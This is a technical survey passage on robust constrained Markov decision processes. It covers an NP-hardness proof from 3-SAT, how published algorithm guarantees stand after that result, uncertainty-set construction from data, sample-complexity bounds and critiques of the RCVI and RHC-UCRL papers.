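Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding an $\epsilon$-optimal policy for an RCMDP is NP-hard even when each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause joins three parts, called literals, with "or", as in "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$".

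The corresponding RCMDP works as follows.

1. From the start state, every action leads to a clause, and the adversary chooses which one.
2. At a clause, the policy picks one of its three literals and moves to the state of that variable.
3. The process stays in the variable's state for ever, and at every step the policy chooses "true" or "false".

Each clause has its own cost. With $\gamma=0.9$, this cost is about 0.909 for a step in the clause's own state. In the states of the clause's three variables, it is 0.909 per step when the choice makes the clause's literal true and 1 when the choice makes the literal false. It is zero in all other states.

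The value 0.909, which is $1/(2-\gamma)$, ensures that the worst kernel for each cost is the one that leads to that cost's clause. From that clause, the discounted total is at least $0.909/0.1=9.09$. From any other clause, the first step costs 0 and each later step costs at most 1, so the total is at most 9.

Measured from the start state, the lowest possible worst-case cost for each clause is therefore $0.9\times 9.09=8.18$, which is also the clause's budget. A policy stays within this budget only if it picks a literal that it always makes true. Picking a literal that is always false adds $\gamma^2/(2-\gamma)$, or about 0.736, to the cost.

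If some assignment satisfies the formula, the policy that follows it meets every budget. Any policy, including a randomised one, also defines an assignment, in which a variable is true if the policy chooses "true" for it more than half the time. If the formula has no solution, this assignment fails some clause. Each literal in that clause is then false at least half the time under the policy, which therefore exceeds the clause's budget by at least 0.368. So a feasible policy exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

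The problem stays hard even if the policy may exceed each budget slightly. An algorithm that could always find a policy exceeding no budget by more than, say, 0.3 when a feasible one exists would also settle the puzzle, because a given policy's worst-case costs are easy to compute.

The difficulty arises because one clause may require $x$ to be true while another requires it to be false, and a stationary policy must use the same action probabilities in the state for $x$ whichever clause it came from.

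### What the proof covers

The hardness result applies to stationary policies, whether deterministic or randomised. A policy with memory could solve this particular problem trivially by remembering which clause it came from and making the chosen literal true each time.

Deciding exact feasibility is still NP-hard for mixed policies. No policy can go below the budget on any clause, so a mixture meets all the budgets only if every policy in it does. But the 0.368 margin does not hold for mixed policies. A mixture over random assignments fails a clause with three different variables one time in eight, which exceeds each budget by only 0.092.

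The uncertainty set in the proof is finite. Only the first step is uncertain, and there the adversary can pick any clause with probability 1. Letting the adversary choose any probabilities over the clauses would make the set convex but wouldn't change the result, because each cost would then be an average over clauses, and the worst average puts all its weight on one clause. The proof doesn't cover a small ball around a nominal model, which would give the adversary much less freedom.

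The number of budgets grows with the number of clauses, so the result also leaves open whether the problem is hard with a single budget when the set is rectangular.

As for accuracy, the proof covers any $\epsilon$ below

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ this is 0.368 out of a largest possible total of 10, and for $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.485 out of 100. Cruder approximations might still be easy to find.

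The hardness result is much stronger without rectangularity. Kitamura and colleagues show that, for a finite list of kernels, finding an $\epsilon$-optimal policy is NP-hard even without a budget constraint. This holds for any $\epsilon$ below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 3.6 out of a maximum return of 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. Earlier hardness results for robust MDPs mostly concerned evaluating a policy or finding the exact optimum, whereas this one shows that even approximating the optimum is hard when policies are easy to evaluate.

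NP-hardness describes the worst problems of a given size. It doesn't mean that a typical inventory or navigation problem is hard.

### Why one objective is easier

The constructed problem is easy to solve with any single clause cost, because making one of that clause's literals true is enough. More generally, dynamic programming works when there are no budgets and each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set, and it takes polynomial time under Pérez's conditions. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, gives bounds for policy iteration with L1 balls that depend on the number of states and actions but not on the number of digits in the probabilities.

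Handling many budgets is also easy when the kernel is known. The problem is hard only when there are many budgets and the kernel is uncertain.

### The published guarantees after the result

A theorem guaranteeing an $\epsilon$-optimal stationary policy in polynomial time for every rectangular RCMDP would imply P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The other published guarantees are weaker than the withdrawn one or require stronger assumptions.

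| Method | What the theorem promises | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| EpiRC-PGS | An $\epsilon$-optimal policy for general sets | Withdrawn |
| RNPG | An $\epsilon$-optimal policy under strong assumptions | No conflict, because the hard problems break the assumptions |
| RRPO | A near-optimal policy, plus an error proportional to the set's diameter | No conflict, because the hard problems have the largest possible diameter |
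| Mixed-policy game of Zhang and colleagues | A near-optimal mixture, given a way to compute best responses | No conflict, but best responses can be NP-hard |
| Mirror descent of Bossens and Nitanda | Convergence towards the optimum for rectangular sets | In doubt |
| Primal-dual method of Wang, Miao and Zou | Convergence to a stationary point | No conflict, because the point may be far from optimal |
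| RCPO | A limit on how much reward one round can lose | No conflict, because it doesn't promise an optimum |

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, which introduced RNPG, assumes that no kernel makes a transition $1/\gamma$ or more times as likely as the nominal model does. In the 3-SAT construction, each clause has a kernel that leads to it with certainty, so the assumption would require every clause to have a nominal probability above $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is impossible for two or more clauses.

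The assumption that one policy is best from every starting state generally fails too. If one clause needs $x$ to be true and another needs it to be false, the best policy from the state for $x$ chooses "true" or "false" with equal probability, while a policy that satisfies the formula may have to choose "true" every time. No policy has a cost below the budget, so the best policy has no slack.

The hardness result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the RNPG theorem, but it limits how far anyone can extend it. Ganguly and colleagues list relaxing the assumptions about transition probabilities and about a single best policy as future work. Their weaker theorem already drops the slack assumption, so if it could drop these two as well, RNPG would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

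For RRPO, the diameter in the construction is 1, because two kernels can lead to entirely different clauses. This makes the permitted error as large as it can be, so the theorem guarantees little about these problems.

The construction also bears on a problem that Zhang and colleagues left open, which is how to find the best policy for fixed multipliers in general. Here, fixed multipliers set a penalty for each clause the policy fails to satisfy. When the penalties are equal, the best policy is the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and finding it is NP-hard. The game between policy and multiplier can therefore be impractical even when it takes few rounds, because a single round may be too hard to solve.

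Bossens and Nitanda's rates are most directly in question because they describe progress towards the optimum on rectangular sets. Such a rate contradicts the hardness result only if its constants are polynomial in the problem size. The weak step in their proof of the faster rate is a separate reason for caution.

### Problems that exact methods can still solve

Some RCMDPs reduce to a linear program, including Chow and colleagues' robot swarm problem and Zhang and colleagues' problem with a fail state. Solving the robust problem without its budgets first is also worthwhile, because if the resulting policy meets them all, it is optimal for the RCMDP.

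General-purpose solvers are another option for small problems with structured uncertainty. In *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, Varagapriya (2025) writes each transition probability as an observed value plus an unknown deviation. Linear inequalities limit the deviations in each state. Second-order cone constraints, which bound the length of a vector, can also limit them, for example by keeping them inside an ellipsoid. Deviations for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

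For a fixed policy, the worst-case cost involves products of each state's occupancy and its deviations. Varagapriya replaces each product with a new variable, which makes the search for the worst kernel a convex problem that solvers handle well. Replacing this maximisation with its dual gives a minimisation, which can be combined with the policy search in one program.

The merged program is equivalent to the RCMDP restricted to stationary policies, but it contains products of action probabilities and dual variables, so it isn't convex. A global solver such as Gurobi can still narrow the range that must contain the optimum. Restricting the problem to stationary policies can matter, since earlier work gives an example where a policy that changes over time does better.

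Varagapriya tested this on a machine that ages and needs repairs. The owner minimises the working cost and must keep a second cost, for lost or inferior production, at or below 170. The model has seven states and a discount factor of 0.6. A parameter $\sigma$ controls most of the uncertainty by letting a probability $p$ fall by up to $\sigma p$ or rise by up to $\sigma(1-p)$. A few probabilities that looked implausible in the data have their own, wider ranges.

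| $\sigma$ | Lowest worst-case working cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.7 |
| 0.03 | 107.9 |
| 0.05 | 122.5 |
| 0.07 | 137.5 |
| 0.10 | Between 157.8 and 160.0 |
| 0.30 | No feasible policy |

Much of this cost comes from letting every probability be wrong at once. When Varagapriya also limited the combined length of the deviations in each state to 0.01, the solver found a feasible policy with a worst-case cost of 90.4 at $\sigma=0.3$, where no policy had been feasible without this limit.

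The extra constraint made the program harder to solve. Of the 18 cases with a length limit, the solver found the exact optimum in three and showed that one was infeasible. In the other 14, it had only a range for the optimum when the four-hour time limit ran out, and the widest gap was 18%. The solver did worse on larger machines. With a two-hour limit, the gaps in unsolved cases ranged from 3% to 44% for 10 states and from 5% to 88% for 25 states, and only one of the 25-state gaps was below 10%.

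An unfinished run is still useful, because the solver returns a feasible policy and a limit on how much better any stationary policy could be. The gradient methods don't supply such a limit. In one seven-state case, the solver's policy had a worst-case cost of 120.2, and no stationary policy could cost less than 105.1.

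## Building the uncertainty set from data, and the samples that learning needs

Every method so far takes the uncertainty set as given, but the choice of set can determine whether any policy is feasible. A designer who has data from the real system can use statistics to choose the set's radius.

### Where the 2020 radius comes from

For $n$ samples per state-action pair, $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$, the radius that Russel and colleagues used for their L1 balls is

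$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

To derive it, take one pair with true probabilities $p$ and observed frequencies $\hat p$. The L1 distance between them is twice the largest difference between $p(G)$ and $\hat p(G)$ for any group $G$ of next states. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, gives

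$$\Pr\big(p(G)-\hat p(G)\ge \epsilon/2\big)\le e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Each of the $SA$ pairs has $2^S$ groups, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $SA\,2^S e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the radius.

With 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, 100 samples per state-action pair give a radius of 0.52, and 10,000 give 0.052. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so with fewer than seven samples the set contains every distribution. A robust policy therefore tends to avoid actions with few samples, whether or not they are dangerous.

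Increasing the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the radius at 100 samples only from 0.52 to 0.59. Adding states requires many more samples, because of the $2^S$. With 1,000 states, a radius of 0.52 takes about 5,200 samples per pair, or 21 million in total, compared with 4,000 in total for the small problem.

### What 95% confidence covers

The safety guarantee is now statistical. Before the data are collected, there is at least a 95% chance that the resulting set will contain the true kernel. Every feasible policy then keeps its expected cost within budget, but there is no guarantee if the set misses the true kernel. The 95% refers to datasets, so it doesn't mean that 95% of episodes will stay within budget.

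The samples also have to come from the system that will run the policy, and that system must not change afterwards. A million samples from a simulator give a very small uncertainty set around the simulator's transition model, but they don't bring that model any closer to the real system.

Suppose a technician tests $n$ pause requests on the pausing machine, and half of them take effect. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval for $e$ of $0.5\pm\sqrt{\log(40)/(2n)}$.

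| Tests | Range for $e$ | Probability of requesting a pause | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.108 to 0.892 | No feasible policy | None |
| 30 | 0.252 to 0.748 | 0.467 | 1.703 |
| 300 | 0.422 to 0.578 | 0.279 | 1.851 |
| 3,000 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.248 | 1.878 |

The range of 0.25 to 0.75 used so far thus corresponds to about 30 tests. If the technician knew that $e$ was exactly 0.5, the reward would be 1.889, so 3,000 tests recover nearly all of the reward lost to uncertainty.

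If the set is too small, the guarantee may not hold for the real system. A designer who assumed the last row's range after 30 tests would get a policy with a cost of 1.906 at $e=0.4$, and 30 tests can't rule out that value of $e$. If the set is too large, there may be no feasible policy, as happens after 12 tests. The right response then is to test more, since nothing yet suggests that the pause mechanism is faulty.

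### Sets with the wrong shape

An uncertainty set can also have a sensible radius but the wrong shape. An L1 radius of 0.52 lets 26% of the probability move to the worst state at every step. In the worst case, a warehouse robot in the middle of an open floor would have a 26% chance per step of falling down the stairs at the far end, and probably no policy would satisfy the constraints.

The remedy is to exclude next states that are physically impossible. This also shrinks the ball, because the $2^S$ becomes $2^k$ when only $k$ next states are possible. With three possible next states, 100 samples give a radius of 0.42. The opposite mistake is to exclude errors that do occur. A set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence does this, however large its radius, if the real system can reach states that the nominal model never reaches.

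Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that sets built from inequalities like Hoeffding's are overly conservative. One reason is that, for a given policy, the worst-case cost only has to be at least as high as the true cost, which is possible even if the set doesn't contain the true kernel. This requirement depends on one expected value per state-action pair rather than on the probability of every group of states. For one expected value, Hoeffding's inequality has no factor of $2^S$, so in the problem with 1,000 states, the allowance for error would fall from 26% of the range of future costs to about 3%.

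The difficulty is that future costs depend on the policy, which the designer chooses after seeing the data. Petrik and Russell use Bayesian inference to optimise the size and position of each set, and report better solutions with the same guarantee. But Bayesian guarantees depend on the prior, so a designer with a poor prior can lose the protection.

### Tightening the nominal budget instead

A much simpler approach is to plan with the nominal model alone and lower the budget by a margin. The problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP, which a linear program can solve. If the margin is at least as large as the biggest increase in cost that any kernel in the uncertainty set can cause, the policy stays within the original budget.

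For a radius $\rho$ and a maximum step cost $c_{\max}$, the standard bound on that increase is

$$\frac{\gamma\,\rho\,c_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An error of $\rho$ moves at most $\rho/2$ of the probability at each step. Moving that probability changes future cost by at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and summing over the steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this result under its usual name, the simulation lemma, and notes that the bound is quadratic in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

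With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.05$ and a step cost of at most 1, the bound is about 248. Total cost can't exceed 100, so a margin this large would rule out every policy.

The bound is loose because it counts the same damage repeatedly. Once the real process has departed from the nominal one, later departures can't add to a cost that is already at its maximum. Counting only the first departure, with $\tau=\rho/2$, gives

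$$\frac{\gamma\,\tau\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\tau)\big)},$$

which is about 71. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) likewise presents a bound that grows less than linearly with the transition error, and that is tight including its constants.

Even a margin of 71 is too large for most budgets, but some systems need it. Suppose a machine never fails under the nominal model and costs 1 at every step after a failure. A radius of 0.05 allows a 2.5% chance of failure per step, which raises the expected cost from 0 to 71, so a margin that has to work for every system and policy can't be smaller than that.

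An RCMDP instead calculates the increase in cost for each policy. On the pausing machine, the two bounds give margins of 0.5 and 0.4, which lower the budget from 1.889 to 1.389 or 1.489. No policy can meet either budget, because every policy has a cost of at least 1.6 under the nominal model. But the robust policy needs a margin of only 0.1, since its cost rises from 1.789 under the nominal model to 1.889 in the worst case.

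A designer can find such a margin by trial, starting with a small one, solving the linear program, computing the policy's worst-case cost, and repeating with a wider margin until that cost is within budget. The final check provides the guarantee, so this would be a good baseline for any RCMDP algorithm.

Planning on the nominal model with a safety margin can still give up a lot of reward, because the nominal model doesn't show which policies are sensitive to errors. Suppose a robot can stay at home, with no reward or cost, or take one of two routes. Both routes have a nominal cost of 2, and the budget is 3. The coastal route earns 10 but could cost 6, while the inland route earns 9.9 and never costs more than 2.1. Whatever the margin, the linear program selects the coastal route over the inland one, because it earns more at the same nominal cost. To keep the worst-case cost within budget,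 the robot can take the coastal route only half the time, for an average reward of 5. Always taking the inland route would earn 9.9 and stay within budget.

### Remembering what is left of the budget

The gradient methods described earlier all search for policies that use only the current state, except that Zhang and colleagues use mixed policies. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that this restriction can lower the guaranteed reward even with rectangular sets. They study undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps and require a safety score to reach a threshold.

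In their example, rewritten with a cost and a budget, the agent first moves to a left state with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to a right state. The left state has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the right state has neither. Both lead to a last state, where the agent can take a bold action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a careful action with neither. The budget is 1.

A policy with memory can be careful after left and bold after right. Every run then has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, whatever the kernel. No policy can guarantee more, because reward and cost are always equal. A policy that depends only on the last state must behave the same way after left and right. It can be bold at most 40% of the time, since the cost from the left state may already average 0.6, and it guarantees a reward of only $0.4+0.4=0.8$.

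Memory helps because it makes the policy respond to the true kernel. If that kernel sends more runs left, the policy acts carefully more often. On the pausing machine, one policy with memory requests a pause with probability $1/9$ at the first step, then at every running step until one takes effect, and never again. Its worst-case cost equals the budget, and its guaranteed reward is 1.762, compared with 1.7 for the best stationary policy and 1.727 for the coin toss.

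Remembering the whole history is impractical, so Ganguly and Ghosh add one number, the remaining budget, to the state. This is enough in their example because the remaining budget is 0 after left and 1 after right.

They also claim, wrongly, that it is always enough. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action for a given state and remaining budget, but for a policy with a longer memory, those frequencies depend on the kernel.

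Suppose left and right have no reward or cost. Left leads with probability 0.75 to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and right leads there with probability 0.25. Otherwise the process passes through a cost-free state. The last choice is as before. With a budget of 0.75, a policy that can use the earlier choice of left or right guarantees a reward of 0.75 by always being careful after left and tossing a coin after right. A policy that uses only the remaining budget can guarantee at most 0.694.

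### Planning backwards with a budget

The algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), works backwards from the last step. At each step it goes through the following stages.

1. Draw $N$ samples from a simulator for every state-action pair, and use the frequencies as the nominal model.
2. For every state and every level of remaining budget, compute each action's worst-case future reward and cost from the tables for the next step.
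3. Choose the action probabilities that maximise the worst-case reward, subject to the worst-case future cost fitting the remaining budget. This is a small linear program, with a slight allowance for sampling error.
4. Where no action fits the remaining budget, take the one with the highest reward.

The third stage is stricter than an RCMDP, which limits only the average cost from the start. Suppose the bold action in the first example costs 0.5 instead of 1. RCVI still takes the careful action after left, because no budget remains, and it guarantees a reward of 1. But runs that go right use only half the budget. A policy that takes the bold action 80% of the time, regardless of the past, guarantees 1.2. One that always takes it after right and takes it two thirds of the time after left guarantees about 1.27.

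RCVI's choice of action in the last stage can push the average cost over the budget. Suppose an early cost of 1 occurs with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, the last state offers the original bold and careful actions, and the budget is 0.6. Always taking the careful action costs 0.5 on average, which is within the budget. After an early cost, neither action can stay within the remaining budget, and RCVI takes the bold one. Without an early cost, it takes the bold action 60% of the time. Its average cost is 1.3, more than twice the budget.

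More samples wouldn't fix either example. Ganguly and Ghosh say that states with no feasible action are rarely reached, but the early cost in the example occurs half the time. Their guarantee therefore holds only for a narrower problem, in which the policy must be able to stay within the remaining budget from every state it reaches.

### How many samples

For that narrower problem, the sample bound is about $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating one step's worst-case value from $N$ samples gives an error of order $H/\sqrt N$, and the errors add up over $H$ steps to about $H^2/\sqrt N$. Keeping the total below $\epsilon$ takes about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs at each of the $H$ steps.

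*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to learn under a single unknown kernel. Its algorithm learns from complete episodes, without a simulator that can start in any state. If small violations are acceptable, it needs about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the known lower bound for problems with no budget. To rule out violations, it plans with a slightly lower budget. This margin covers only sampling error, so it can shrink as data accumulate. With no violations allowed, the algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is how far the lowest-cost policy stays below the budget.

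The table converts episodes to single transitions. The last column is for 10 states, 4 actions, 100 steps, $\epsilon=1$ and $\zeta=10$.

| Result | Permitted violation | Transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one kernel | $\epsilon$ | $SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ | 4 billion |
| Liu and colleagues, one kernel | None | $SAH^6/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 400 billion |
| Ganguly and Ghosh, L1 sets | $\epsilon$ | $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ | 400 billion |

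These are upper bounds without constants, so they show how the number of samples required grows, not how many a project will need. When small violations are acceptable, the bound for the robust learner is larger by a factor of $H$, even though that learner has the more convenient kind of access.

In their list of contributions, Ganguly and Ghosh give the same bound for sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the bound in their theorem for those sets includes a factor of $1/(\rho p)^2$, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. This factor is four million when $\rho=0.05$ and $p=0.01$. For robust learning without a budget, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) has a theorem for radii up to 1 in which the minimum sample size per pair grows roughly as $1/p$.

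RCVI uses samples only to estimate the centre of the uncertainty set. The designer fixes the radius in advance, and more simulator data does not shrink it. This is right if the radius represents the difference between the simulator and reality, but the designer must then choose the hardest number in the problem by judgement, because the sample bound does not help to set the radius.

### Samples are not computing time

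A sample bound limits how much data an algorithm needs, but not how long it takes to compute a policy from that data. In the 3-SAT construction, finding a good stationary policy is NP-hard even though the uncertainty set is fully known.

RCVI shows the same separation. It can use one set of samples for every level of remaining budget, because the costs are known and only the next state is uncertain. Tracking the budget therefore needs hardly any extra data, but it needs more computing. Ganguly and Ghosh cover a range of length $2H$ with a grid of spacing $\epsilon/H$, which takes $2H^2/\epsilon$ points rather than the $2H/\epsilon$ they report. For the example in the table, that means 20,000 budget levels and 20 million small linear programs. A second budget would square the number of levels, to 400 million.

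RCVI doesn't conflict with the hardness result because that result requires many budgets, and this growth would then make the grid too large to compute with.

### The tests of RCVI

Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with RNPG and a robust version of CRPO on a six-state river problem and a random ten-state Garnet problem, using Kullback-Leibler sets. On the river, all three reached about the same reward. RCVI took about 50 iterations and stayed within budget, while the other two needed nearly 500 to get within it. On Garnet, RCVI converged at least 15 times as fast, though it occasionally exceeded the budget in the process.

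They conclude that RCVI needs fewer samples, but the charts show the number of iterations. One iteration of backward planning and one gradient step can use very different amounts of data and computing, so the comparison doesn't show that RCVI needs less of either.

The paper also lists 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 4 for the river, but with the listed costs and no discounting, even the lowest-cost policy would total about 50. The code presumably discounts or rescales the total. The tests use 1,000 samples per pair, far fewer than the theorem's bound, whose leading term is a trillion for 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=1$.

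### Learning against a live opponent

Some uncertainty comes from other agents, such as a driver who may brake for a merging car or speed up to block it. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) models this with an explicit adversary. The next state is $f(s,a,\bar a)$ plus noise, where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action and $f$ is unknown. The learner needs no nominal model or radius, but must keep the cost within budget against every adversary policy.

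This approach still defines an uncertainty set, although they present it as a departure from such sets, which they consider unable to capture an opponent that reacts. Each adversary policy produces a transition kernel, so the possible adversary policies define the set, and in any RCMDP the worst kernel already depends on the learner's policy. The difference is that the designer lists the opponent's possible actions instead of choosing a distance.

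Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, runs one episode at a time and fits a model of $f$ to all the data observed so far, with an error band around each prediction. It chooses the learner's policy using the most favourable dynamics within the band, which encourages the learner to try actions whose effects are uncertain. It then chooses the adversary's policy using the least favourable dynamics. The learner maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times any cost above the budget, and the adversary minimises the same quantity. Staying under budget adds nothing to this objective, so one adversary can attack whichever of reward and cost is more vulnerable.

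Because the algorithm picks both policies, it has to control the opponent during training. This is possible on a test track with a hired driver, but not in ordinary traffic.

Ganguly and colleagues bound two totals over $T$ episodes. Regret sums the shortfall in worst-case reward of each episode's policy relative to the best feasible policy. The violation total sums the cost above budget in each episode, and episodes under budget don't offset it. If a learner alternates between 1 over and 1 under budget for 100 episodes, its violation total is 50, whereas the measure that Liu and colleagues use would give 0. However, the violation total measures cost only under the adversary actually played, which may not be the one that makes the cost highest.

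Both totals grow more slowly than $T$ if the model is easy enough to learn, so the averages per episode approach zero. The rate depends on the penalty $\lambda$, which the theorem sets to $T^{\kappa}$. A larger penalty reduces violation but multiplies the regret bound. Ignoring the terms for how hard the model is to learn, regret grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$ and violation as the larger of $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{1-\kappa}$. The best compromise is $\kappa=1/4$, where both grow as $T^{3/4}$. At that rate, reducing the average violation tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

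The constants are a bigger problem. Both bounds include a factor raised to the power $H$, because a small prediction error can grow at every step. If the base is 2, the resulting term is about 1,000 for a 10-step episode and about $10^{30}$ for a 100-step one. RH-UCRL, the earlier algorithm without a budget, has the same weakness.

The tests used two standard control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, with an adversary that disturbed the motion at every step. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30, while RH-UCRL exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. On Pendulum, RHC-UCRL stayed within its cost limit but earned less reward than RH-UCRL, which exceeded the limit.

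The tests compared the method only with RH-UCRL, which ignores the constraints. They therefore show that the penalty works, but a constrained learner with no adversary might have done as well.
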